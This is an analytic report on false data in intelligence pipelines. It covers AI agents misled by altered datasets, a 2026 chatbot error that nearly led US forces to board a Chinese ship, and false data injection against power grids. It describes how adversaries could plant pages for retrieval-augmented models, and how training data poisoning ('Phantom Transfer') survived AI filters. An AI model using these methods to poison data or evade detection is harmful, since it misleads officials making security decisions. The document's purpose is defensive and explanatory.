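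Two of the alterations exploited the lack of genuine data after a certain date. The records of Philadelphia traffic stops ended in mid-2018, so the researchers invented records up to the end of 2024. They also invented hiring studies from after 2021. Intelligence analysts often face a similar gap, because the most recent information matters most and other sources may not yet have confirmed it.

The results may not apply equally to all subjects, because the researchers chose disputed social questions and agents might resist false data more strongly when scientists largely agree on the answer. The researchers also gave the agents a search tool and told them to search the four platforms with it first. In a few runs without this instruction, the agents still looked for datasets on their own. Another language model judged most of the results, but its judgements agreed well with a person's on a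 random tenth of the runs. None of the questions concerned military threats, and an agent restricted to a ministry's own archive would not have found the files.

### Whether warnings helped

Asking more critical questions led to fewer false conclusions but did not make the agents better at recognising false data. The agents reached false conclusions in 61 per cent of runs with the shortest questions and 27 per cent with longer questions that asked for a critical analysis. Part of the improvement came from agents not downloading the altered dataset, or deciding that it did not suit the more detailed question. They flagged the dataset in 3 per cent of runs with the short questions and 6 per cent with the critical ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

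Gyevnár and colleagues then ran another 450 tests using the short questions. In a third of them, they told the agent to behave like an honest, critical and statistically careful scientist. In another third, they gave it the same description and also required an audit of each dataset. In the rest, they gave it neither instruction.

| Instructions | Runs that used the altered data | Runs with false findings, including those with doubts | Runs that flagged a problem |
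|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86% | 77% | 8% |
| Careful scientist | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Careful scientist and audit | 40% | 9% | 77% |

With the description of a careful scientist, 17 per cent of runs still produced false findings and no warning. The audit reduced this to zero. The agent had to look for published papers that used each dataset, check its popularity, look for odd statistics, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether someone had manipulated it. The researchers did not test an explicit warning about manipulation without the other four checks, so they could not measure its effect alone. Comparison with related datasets was the check most strongly associated with a high-risk rating, followed by odd statistics. The researchers think the warning may have helped mainly by making the agents consider manipulation as a possible explanation.

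Using several agents could catch more false data, because they often disagreed about which datasets were suspicious. With the careful-scientist instructions, the detection rate rose by 41 percentage points when a dataset counted as suspicious if any of the three agents flagged it. But a ministry that did this would also get the false alarms from all three. In three of the 150 audited runs, the agent recommended against using a genuine dataset because it contained real statistical oddities.

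The audit might work less well against an adversary who knew about it. Some of the altered files contained simple mistakes, such as impossible values, which a careful forger could remove. Popularity is also a weak check, because an adversary can create accounts to download or recommend a file. The comparison between datasets is harder to defeat, but the researchers placed only one altered version online at a time. An adversary who uploaded several that agreed with each other could make the genuine dataset look like the outlier.

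## The 2026 intelligence report on a Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, according to CNN. CNN attributed the report to an error, and there is no public evidence that anyone planted false data. But a chatbot's mistake gained authority as it moved through a channel that officers trusted, and a planted falsehood could have taken the same route.

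### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. It circulated across the US military and caused immediate alarm.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* summarises the account CNN's sources gave. US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format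 the answer as a standard intelligence report and sent it to military officials.

Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already flying when officials looked at the intelligence more closely. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which was wrong about the cargo. The operation did not go ahead, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship sailed on.

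It is unclear what prompted the closer look. If officials check the intelligence before every boarding, they caught the error by following military procedure, though very late, but if one officer happened to have doubts, the outcome depended on luck.

### What the unnamed sources support

CNN asked the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific about the incident but got no reply. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which carries a summary by the news agency AFP, notes that US Central Command did not immediately respond either. The account of the incident therefore depends on people CNN did not name, and only part of it has the support of four sources:

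| Claim | Unnamed sources, as Israel National News counts them |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Aircraft were already in the air | Two |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" | One |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies | One |

The four may not be fully independent, since people who attended the same briefing would all be familiar with the incident.

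News outlets in several countries repeated the story within days, but their articles summarise CNN's and add almost no evidence that it is true. Some made it more dramatic. The headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* described components of a weapons programme as "nuclear arms on board". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* opened by claiming that the report had almost started World War III. CNN's source had said only that it "almost started a war", which is one person's opinion of what might have followed a boarding.

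Several important facts are still unknown:

- **The cargo.** CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.
- **The tool.** The chatbot could have been a commercial product or a government one.
- **The source documents.** Nobody has said publicly whether the manifest, the intercepts or the public information contained anything false.
- **The earlier checks.** TechRadar points out that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force, or on whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

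The source documents matter most for deciding whether this was only an error. Even an accurate manifest could have led to it. If the manifest listed vacuum pumps, for example, which are used in both uranium enrichment and food packaging, a chatbot could have picked the wrong use without inventing anything. Language models also "hallucinate", meaning that they make claims without any basis.

### How the claim gained credibility

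The manifest was evidence about the cargo, even if the analyst needed help to interpret it. After the chatbot answered, the claim looked better supported at each step, although nothing in the published account suggests that anyone had learned more about what was on board.

The mixture of secret and public material would at first have made the finding seem to have support from two kinds of collection, which NATO doctrine associates with high confidence. But a source can be included without supporting the conclusion. If an intercept mentioned only the ship's arrival time, the analyst could still have written truthfully that the assessment used signals intelligence. If the intercept quoted the manifest, both sources relied on the same document.

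The chatbot's claim was then put into the standard format, which Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. That trust is reasonable if analysts normally check a claim before they write it up. Software can now produce the format without that check, and it can also remove expressions of doubt. If the chatbot first wrote that the material "could" have a nuclear use and the formatting step dropped the "could", officers would have read a guess as a finding. It is unknown whether that happened here.

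The claim may have seemed better supported as the report circulated. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials treated the document as regular intelligence. An officer who heard the claim from two headquarters might have thought that one was confirming the other, as analysts did with Curveball's reports. The preparations could also have made the claim more convincing, because a pilot already in the air would reasonably assume that someone had checked the reason for the flight.

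The Admiralty code requires grading the source and the content separately. This would have helped only if someone had also graded the chatbot, because the known mistake was in how the chatbot interpreted its sources, which may all have been sound.

The war also made the claim easier to believe. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* traces the war to the US vow not to let Iran have nuclear weapons. Officers therefore had reason to expect such a shipment, just as analysts in 2002 had expected to find weapons in Iraq.

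### What an adversary would have had to control

An adversary could have caused the same result on purpose by controlling only one thing early in the process. The analyst's work, the formatting and the distribution list would have contributed to that result without further interference.

Summaries of CNN's story differ on who combined the secret and public material, which affects where it would have been easiest to interfere. Most say the chatbot did, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it a mixture of the two. If the chatbot searched for public information itself, a forger could have planted a page for it to find, but if the analyst selected the material, the forger would have had to deceive the analyst first.

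| What the adversary controls | What it could do | Main difficulty | Would going back to the sources expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public page or database | Describe an ordinary part as a nuclear component | Predicting the analyst's question | Probably, if someone checks the page against others |
| The ship's paperwork | List a suspicious item | Needs help from someone who handles the cargo documents | Perhaps not without inspecting the cargo |
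| A communications channel the US monitors | Send a false message about the cargo | Knowing that the US is listening | Perhaps not, because the intercept would be genuine |
| The chatbot's training data | Make it more likely to see nuclear uses | Very hard to aim at one cargo | Yes, because the documents would not support the answer |
| The analyst's account | Write the false report directly | Needs a break-in or an insider | Yes, if someone calls the analyst |

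A public page would probably be the easiest option. The PoisonedRAG experiments showed that a few false passages can determine a model's answer, and few genuine documents are likely to describe the cargo of one particular ship. The forger could not test the page on a classified system, but a commercial one might be a close enough substitute. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Israel National News.

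The check that stopped the boarding might not have stopped such an attack. Officials could catch the chatbot's mistake by comparing its answer with the material it had used. If that material had included a forged manifest, the manifest would have supported the answer. Officials would still have discovered that AI had helped write the report, which might have made them suspicious, but they would have needed separate evidence about the cargo to know the report was false.

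### How US agencies use AI for analysis

The Pentagon wanted analysts to use chatbots in 2026. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, published a strategy for speeding up the military's use of AI. Hindustan Times reports that a memo announcing the strategy called for making leading American models available to three million military and civilian personnel "at all classification levels".

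Hegseth had already launched GenAI.mil, a platform he promoted for research, formatting documents and analysing video and images. The first two uses match what the analyst did, but The New Republic notes that it is unclear whether the analyst used GenAI.mil. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists several other possible suppliers, including SpaceXAI, which reportedly agreed in February to let the military use its Grok model.

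According to Pentagon figures reported by TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. That is roughly 15 to 75 prompts per person, so many may have used it only occasionally. The figures do not show how many prompts involved intelligence.

The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform that summarises public information and lets analysts ask questions through a chatbot. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, which helps its analysts find the few relevant intercepts among millions. Project Maven, a US military programme, applies image recognition to pictures and video from operations. Some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with very little human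 involvement.

These systems can pass errors to one another. A chatbot may be working from another model's translation of an intercept, and an analyst who finds a mistake in the final report may have to check both models' output to find where it began.

The agencies plan to expand their use of AI. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported in April that the CIA had used AI to produce a report with no human involvement. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, said that all its analytic platforms would have AI "co-workers" within two years. DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026) reported that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reported that the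 NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to make some tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster".

The Cipher Brief points out that an analyst may get a machine-generated connection in seconds but wait hours or days for other agencies' views, validation of the sources and approval. During a war, analysts may be tempted to skip these slower steps, during which a colleague might have asked how the analyst knew what was on the ship. Some officials told CNN that AI was already putting pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. Several sources also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. These are impressions, whereas experiments have measured how far people rely on automated advice.

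### Rules for checking and labelling AI-assisted reports

US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and that they have no common standards for verifying the results. A command or agency may have strict rules of its own, but an officer who receives a report from elsewhere may not know which rules its author followed.

US agencies also have common standards for intelligence analysis in general, which they adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, in which Curveball played a part. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article, says that Intelligence Community Directive 203 lists nine such standards. It argues that their designers expected information to be scarce and secret, and reports to be long and written. The underlying methods encourage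 analysts to show their work, which becomes difficult when a chatbot has done part of it and the analyst cannot reconstruct how.

The CIA was still working on this problem in 2026, when Ellis said that analysts were experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite findings that AI had helped produce. The Cipher Brief treats several questions as open, including how much confidence such findings deserve and how to separate a machine's synthesis from a person's judgement. In June the White House issued a memorandum directing the adoption of advanced AI for military and intelligence operations, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, so adoption was proceeding while analysts were still testing ways to check AI's findings.

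If reports were labelled only as AI-assisted, the label would soon lose much of its value. If 1 per cent of reports contained a serious error, and AI had helped with all of those and with 90 per cent of the sound ones, the label would raise the estimated chance of a serious error only from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. A label describing what the AI did would be more useful, because using AI to arrange paragraphs is much less risky than using it to identify a ship's cargo.

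Requiring human involvement would not solve the problem either. A human was already involved in the cargo report, since the analyst asked the chatbot about the manifest, had AI format the answer and sent out the result. One source told CNN that the military had "no real guidance" on how human oversight of AI targeting would protect civilians and friendly forces.

Daniel Suitor, a former US government targeting analyst, suggests keeping a fuller record with each report as it passes from one person to the next. It would include the original question, where the sources came from and their limitations, the evidence for and against the judgement, and which AI suggestions a person accepted or rejected. Suitor now works for a company that sells AI systems to intelligence agencies, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but it addresses a real gap. When an analyst pastes only part of a report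 into a chatbot, the person reviewing the result does not know what was left out. With such a record, the officers planning the boarding could have seen that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and could have asked for other evidence before any aircraft took off.

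## Detecting false data before it is combined

In 2026 officials questioned the report on the Chinese ship only after aircraft had taken off. A ministry can test its data much earlier, while each item still has its own value, time and source. Most of these tests compare an item with something else, such as other readings, earlier data from the same feed or a record of who sent the item. A test tends to fail when the forger also controls the data used for comparison.

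### The residual test

Three meters measure the same quantity and read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is the average, 10.0. A meter's residual is its reading minus this estimate, so the residuals are 0.1, −0.1 and 0. The sum of their squares, 0.02, measures how much the readings disagree.

If each meter's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, honest readings will push this sum above about 0.09 only once in a hundred times. That makes 0.09 a reasonable level for an alarm. A forger could add 3 to one, two or all three readings:

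| Readings | Estimate | Sum of squared residuals | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 (all honest) | 10 | 0.02 | No |
| 13.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 11 | 6.62 | Yes |
| 13.1, 12.9, 10.0 | 12 | 6.02 | Yes |
| 13.1, 12.9, 13.0 | 13 | 0.02 | No |

Changing the readings of all three meters does the most damage, and it raises no alarm because the readings agree with each other as well as before.

Changing two of the three meter readings does raise an alarm, but the largest residual, −2.0, belongs to the only unaltered one. If the software takes the obvious step of dropping that reading and recalculating, its estimate gets worse, because the result of 13 comes only from the two false readings, which agree almost perfectly.

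### False readings that fit together

Electricity companies have relied on residual tests for decades. A control centre collects readings of power flows from across the grid and uses them to estimate the grid's state, mainly the voltage angle at each junction. These angles determine how power flows between junctions. In a simplified linear model, the readings and the state are related by

z = Hx + e

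where z is the list of readings, x the list of unknown angles and e the meters' errors. H is a table of numbers that converts any state into the readings it should produce, and it depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. In the example with three meters, x is a single number and H is a column of three ones.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, extended a result they had first published in 2009. They proved that a forger can choose any false change to the state, c, and hide it from the residual test by adding a = Hc to the readings. The control centre calculates its estimate as x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. With the false data included, the estimate becomes

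(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the residuals become

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by exactly the amount the forger chose, but the residuals are the same as before, so no alarm level can separate the false readings from honest ones.

Engineers already knew that several connected errors could mislead a residual test, and had developed more elaborate ways to identify the bad readings. But according to Liu and colleagues, all of those methods still used the size of the residuals to decide whether any readings were bad.

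The same logic applies to the ministry's road sensors. Suppose a road forks near the border, with one sensor before the fork and one on each branch. The left branch leads to the border and the right to a quarry. Unless vehicles stop or turn off, the count before the fork should equal the sum of the two branch counts. A forger who adds 17 vehicles to the left branch alone creates a mismatch. If the forger also adds 17 before the fork, the counts balance and the ministry sees a convoy approaching the border.

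### What the forger needs

The proof assumes that the forger knows H and can change the necessary readings, both of which are hard. Liu and colleagues point out that maintenance and faults frequently change a grid's configuration, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in protected substations, although a forger could also alter readings on their way to the control centre.

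A forger may need to corrupt only a few meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, a forger could usually put a chosen error into one chosen angle by changing ten meters. Changing four was enough to produce some undetected error, and an ordinary computer found a suitable set in about a tenth of a second. A forger who cannot choose which meters to corrupt may need far more. The proof guarantees success with any set of meters only if the set has more meters than the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, which is more than 800 for this grid.

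In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that read the residuals on a simulated grid with 14 junctions. It caught 99 per cent of crude false values but only 7 per cent of those that fitted the grid perfectly. Since it also flagged about 6 per cent of genuine readings, it did no better than chance on the consistent values. A forger who knew only part of the layout was the easiest to catch, easier even than one who knew none of it, because the changes were large and did not fit together.

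The linear model is an approximation, so false readings that fit it may not fit the more accurate equations that describe a real grid. But Hoque and colleagues also simulated a forger who used those equations and moved one angle by four degrees without triggering either of two standard tests. Xiao and Weng (2026) argue in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that the forger does not need a detailed model of the particular grid. Their method uses past measurements and the general form of the equations to learn which readings fit together. Keeping the grid's layout secret may therefore offer little protection if the forger can obtain an archive of old readings.

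The defender can still benefit from knowing the grid's layout better than the forger does. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found, also in simulations, that adding constraints from the layout separated attacked readings from normal ones better than methods that relied only on data.

A ministry would find it harder than a power company to detect false data. No equation determines how much radio traffic should accompany nineteen vehicles, so the ministry's software has to tolerate large disagreements between genuine feeds. A forger would then only need to make the false data roughly consistent.

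### Meters the forger cannot change

A defender can restore the residual test by protecting some of the readings. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* showed that, in the linear model, protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. This set has as many readings as there are unknowns, and together the readings determine every unknown. Any false change to the state would then have to alter at least one protected reading, which the forger cannot do.

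The road fork has two unknowns, the numbers of vehicles on the left and right branches. If the ministry protects only the sensor before the fork, a forger cannot invent a convoy but can make a real one appear to take the other branch. When nineteen trucks take the right branch to the quarry, the forger subtracts nineteen from the right count and adds nineteen to the left, and the counts still balance. If the ministry also protects the sensor on the right branch, any false count on the left will create a mismatch, so the third sensor doesn't need protection.

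Full protection is expensive on a large grid because there are so many unknowns. Dán and Sandberg, in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, designed methods for smaller budgets. For each reading, they calculate the fewest places a forger would have to corrupt to change it undetected. They then protect the place that appears most often in these smallest attacks, and repeat until the money runs out. This makes the remaining attacks harder without ruling them out. They also consider a forger who breaks into a substation's transmitter and can change all the substation's readings at once. Full protection then requires every unprotected substation to have a protected neighbour, though this condition alone is not always enough.

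Another option is to measure an unknown directly with a separate instrument. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) notes that a secured phasor measurement unit, a device that measures the voltage angle at a junction, prevents an attacker from falsifying that angle. The ministry's equivalent might be a camera on the border road with its own power supply and data link. If the camera shared a relay with the vibration sensors, someone who controlled the relay could falsify the data from both.

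### Medians and trimmed means

A defender who cannot tell which readings are false can still limit the damage they do by using robust aggregation instead of an ordinary average, which a single value can shift by any amount if it is extreme enough. One robust method is the median, the middle value when the readings are in order, or the average of the middle two if their number is even. Another is the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

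Suppose ten feeds score the danger at the border from 0 to 100, and on a quiet night their scores are 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38. A forger takes over some of the feeds, starting with the lowest scores, and sets them all to 100. The trimmed mean in this table discards the two highest and two lowest scores:

| False scores | Average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
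| 1 | 37.8 | 31.7 | 31 |
| 2 | 45.4 | 33.3 | 33 |
| 3 | 52.8 | 45 | 35 |
| 4 | 60 | 56.7 | 37 |
| 5 | 67 | 68 | 69 |

If the ministry sends a brigade when the score reaches 50, the forger must falsify three feeds to defeat the average, four to defeat the trimmed mean and five to defeat the median. The median stays within the range of the honest values if fewer than half the values are false. A trimmed mean that discards 20 per cent of the values from each end stays within that range if no more than 20 per cent are false.

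Even with this guarantee, the result can be wrong. Four false scores raise the median from 30 to 37, and a similar rise on a tenser night could lead to the brigade being sent.

Weighting the sources can also remove much of the median's protection. A weighted median tolerates false data only if the corrupted feeds have less than half of the total weight, regardless of how many feeds that is. If the ministry's sensor line has half the weight, as in the earlier weighted-average example, an attacker can defeat the median by corrupting that one feed.

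The main drawback is that a true warning can look like a false one. If raiders approach through a valley that only one feed covers, that feed's score of 100 raises the median from 30 to 31. The ministry could reduce this danger by sending every discarded extreme score to an analyst.

Robust aggregation also depends on the feeds all measuring roughly the same thing. It doesn't work when each feed is a separate weak sign of a threat. In the earlier example of 200 independent indicators, about 20 appear in an ordinary week and 26 in the week before a raid. The median indicator is absent in both cases, so a model that used the median would never predict a raid.

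### Detecting copies

Agreement among sources is reassuring only if the sources are independent. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends relying on consensus for data collected from the open web. For example, a developer might trust a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, because a forger would then have to corrupt all those sites. But someone who owns many websites can publish the same false caption on all of them. The Pravda network had about 150 sites, so the ministry needs to identify copies before it counts sources.

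The simplest method is to calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each document. Identical documents have identical hashes, but changing one comma produces a completely different hash. The NSA guidance therefore also suggests methods for finding near-duplicates, including fuzzy matching and clustering.

One kind of fuzzy matching splits each text into overlapping runs of three words and measures the proportion of different runs that two texts share. For example, "Thirty army trucks crossed the river at Dolna on Monday night" and "Thirty army trucks crossed the river at Dolna late on Monday" have nine runs each and share six. That makes twelve different runs, so the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. An independent witness's report, such as "I counted about thirty lorries on the bridge", would share no runs with either sentence. But a language model's paraphrase, such as "Some 30 military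 vehicles passed over Dolna's bridge", would also share none, so this method would miss it.

Shared mistakes can reveal copying even when the wording differs. Suppose two newspapers each name the wrong village in one report out of twenty, and a wrong report is equally likely to name any of ten other villages. If they work independently, the chance that both name the same wrong village is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.00025. If the second always copies the first, the chance is 0.05, which is 200 times higher. Both naming the right village is only about 1.05 times as likely with copying as with independent work (0.95 divided by 0.95²). One shared error is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than dozens of matching correct reports.

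Kaspersky deliberately used this principle in its experiment with planted false labels. The method only works once someone knows the truth and can recognise the mistake. That may take months for a report from a remote border village, but the ministry could work out from old reports which outlets copy each other and apply the result to new reports.

Once the software has found a group of copies, it should usually count them as one item and keep it. Many honest newspapers print the same agency story, so deleting the whole group would throw away a true report.

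### Drift tests

A forger who controls a single feed may change it in steps too small for any test of individual readings to notice. A drift test adds these small deviations together. One common version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + reading − expected value − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up, and an alarm sounds when the total passes a set level. Suppose the allowance is half a standard deviation and the alarm level is five standard deviations. False readings that average one standard deviation above normal would each look harmless, since about one genuine reading in six is at least that high. But after the allowance is subtracted, each would add an average of half a standard deviation to the total, which would reach the alarm level after about ten readings.

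The test depends on the expected value, which most systems keep updating because conditions change. A patient forger can use these updates to raise the expected value gradually. Suppose the ministry starts from an ordinary night of two vehicles, and each night moves its expected count a tenth of the way towards the latest reading. The forger adds one false vehicle, then another every five nights. The readings stay only about two vehicles above the expected count, so a drift test with an allowance of three never accumulates anything. After twelve weeks, an ordinary night appears to have about nineteen vehicles. On the night of the raid, the forger stops adding false vehicles, and the sensor correctly reports nineteen real ones without raising an alarm.

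Hoque and colleagues measured this weakness on simulated grids with 14 and 118 junctions. They introduced a false change in one voltage angle at different speeds, using readings that would pass the residual test, and ran 50 trials at each speed. They tested two detectors and aimed for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each. One was a CUSUM that set its expected values from the recent trend. The other had learned which combinations of angles ordinary changes in demand produce, and measured how far each new estimate lay from those patterns.

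| Change per step | Drift test, 14 junctions | Pattern test, 14 junctions | Drift test, 118 junctions | Pattern test, 118 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The pattern test did better on slow changes because it responds to the total error, not to how quickly the error grew. But on the larger grid, it missed about half of the slowest attacks. A forger could also try to imitate an ordinary pattern by coordinating changes at several junctions, though this is difficult if the forger wants to change only one particular angle. On the smaller grid, an average of 88 per cent of such a change fell outside the normal patterns.

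These results are a reason for caution about the NSA guidance that gradual changes are more likely to come from data drift, meaning natural change in the data over time, and abrupt ones from an attacker. That may be true of most changes, but a forger who has read the guidance has a good reason to go slowly. The ministry could also keep an older baseline, comparing this March with last March, for example. A new quarry would set off the same alarm as a forger, but someone could visit the site to check whether the quarry exists.

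### Signed data and provenance records

A digital signature lets the ministry check where a message came from, while the tests so far examine what it contains. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the code. If a forger without the secret key changes the message or sends a new one, the check fails.

The NSA guidance recommends signing the original version of any dataset that affects how a model learns. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision, and a signed, append-only record should keep the full history of changes. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, developers should stop the run and look for alterations.

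Many public image collections are only lists of web addresses, so the pictures can change after someone compiles the list. When a domain name expires, a forger can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The guidance reports that buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection of 700 million images. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, a developer can discard any download that doesn't match.

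Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles twice a month at predictable times, so a forger can insert a false edit just before an article is copied, leaving volunteers no time to remove it. The guidance cites an analysis suggesting that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. A hash would not reveal the false edit because the original copy already contains it. The guidance instead recommends copying articles in a random order, or freezing them long enough for someone to review recent edits.

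A valid signature is evidence that a message came from the holder of the key and has not changed since. It is not evidence that the message is true, and the guidance quotes a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits. Several of the earlier cases show how much this leaves open:

- A signature could have stopped someone without HMS Defender's key from inserting a false track under its name. It would not have stopped GPS spoofing, because the ship's own equipment would have signed the wrong position.
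- Curveball could have signed all his reports, and so could the services that passed them on.
- The people who hijacked AP's Twitter account might have been able to post with a valid signature if the account held the key.

Signatures may also make a priority feed more dangerous if people treat "verified" as a rating of the content. An officer using the Admiralty code should count a valid signature toward the source's reliability letter but not toward the report's credibility number.

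A provenance record is often most useful after someone has discovered a falsehood. If the ministry learns in June that an adversary has controlled a sensor since March, a complete record will identify every reading the sensor sent in that time and every estimate that used those readings. In 2002, US analysts were still using a report from a known fabricator. Software with such a record could have marked that report and everything that depended on it, but only if someone had entered the warning about the source.

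### Twenty false items among 100,000

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when false data is rare. Suppose the ministry receives 100,000 items in a month, 20 of which are forgeries. Its detector flags 95 per cent of forgeries (its sensitivity) and 1 per cent of genuine items (its false-alarm rate). On average, it would flag 19 forgeries and about 1,000 genuine items, so about 98 per cent of its alarms would be false.

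| | Items | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Genuine | 99,980 | about 1,000 | about 98,980 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 1,019 | about 98,981 |

Only 19 of the 1,019 flagged items are false, or about one in 54. The odds rule gives the same answer. The prior odds that an item is false are 20 to 99,980, or about 1 to 5,000. A flag multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio of 95 (0.95 divided by 0.01), giving posterior odds of about 1 to 53. If an analyst needs five minutes for each flag, checking them all would take about 85 hours.

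Experiments can hide this problem by including far more attacks than a working system would face. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector on traffic from power-grid control systems, divided into 7,107 two-minute periods, of which 637 (9 per cent) contained attacks. The detector caught 98 per cent of attacks that blocked reports and 87 per cent of those that replayed old messages, but only 11 per cent of those that changed a value. It missed most of the changed values because it read the messages' headers and not their contents.

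Overall, the detector caught about 45 per cent of the attack periods and raised false alarms in 2.4 per cent of the others. About two-thirds of its flags in the experiment were correct. If only 20 periods in 100,000 contained attacks, the same rates would produce about 9 correct flags and 2,400 false ones. The researchers warn that the false-alarm rate, about six alarms in an eight-hour shift, could lead control-room staff to ignore its alarms.

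A developer's reported sensitivity may also be too high. On another set of grid data, Hoque and colleagues first shuffled the records before dividing them into training and test sets, so near-copies of the test records could appear in the training set. Their detector's average F1 score was 0.96. When they trained it on earlier records and tested it on later ones, as a working system would have to do, the average fell to 0.88.

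A second test can remove many false alarms if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the ministry applies another test with the same error rates to the 1,019 flagged items, and the two tests' errors are independent. About 18 of the forgeries and 10 genuine items would remain, so nearly two-thirds of the final flags would be correct, though one more forgery would be missed. If both tests look for unusual values, however, most of the 1,000 genuine items could fail both. Comparing a reading with other feeds and checking its signature are more likely to err for different reasons. Hershkovitz also argues for several layers of defence, since screening tools have difficulty detecting false data designed to look valid.

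The ministry should not delete the flagged items automatically. Detectors flag unusual items, and the first signs of a real raid are also unusual. The 1,000 genuine items wrongly flagged could include the few reports that mattered most that month.

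## Detecting tampering in the model and in the finished estimate

Some false data will pass every test a ministry applies before it combines its feeds. The ministry can still look for tampering later, either by inspecting the trained model or by checking what the threat estimate depends on. Inspecting the model can reveal only training poisoning, because input injection and retrieval poisoning leave the model unchanged.

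### Poisoned data that filters could not find

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on fine-tuning data that survived eleven defences. They told a "teacher" model to favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to general questions. They then discarded every answer that mentioned the subject or that another model flagged as showing any favour towards it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as a correct conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

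The researchers fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked them fifty versions of "Name your favourite ...". Models trained on clean answers almost never named the chosen subject. This table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named it after training on poisoned answers:

| Favoured subject | A random tenth of the data removed | Filtered by a model that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
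|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

The filter in the middle column had a full description of the attack and its target but found less than 6 per cent of the poisoned answers. Similar filters caught every example of an ordinary backdoor that used an odd trigger word. The favouritism may lie in slight habits of wording spread across thousands of answers, though the researchers have not identified the cause.

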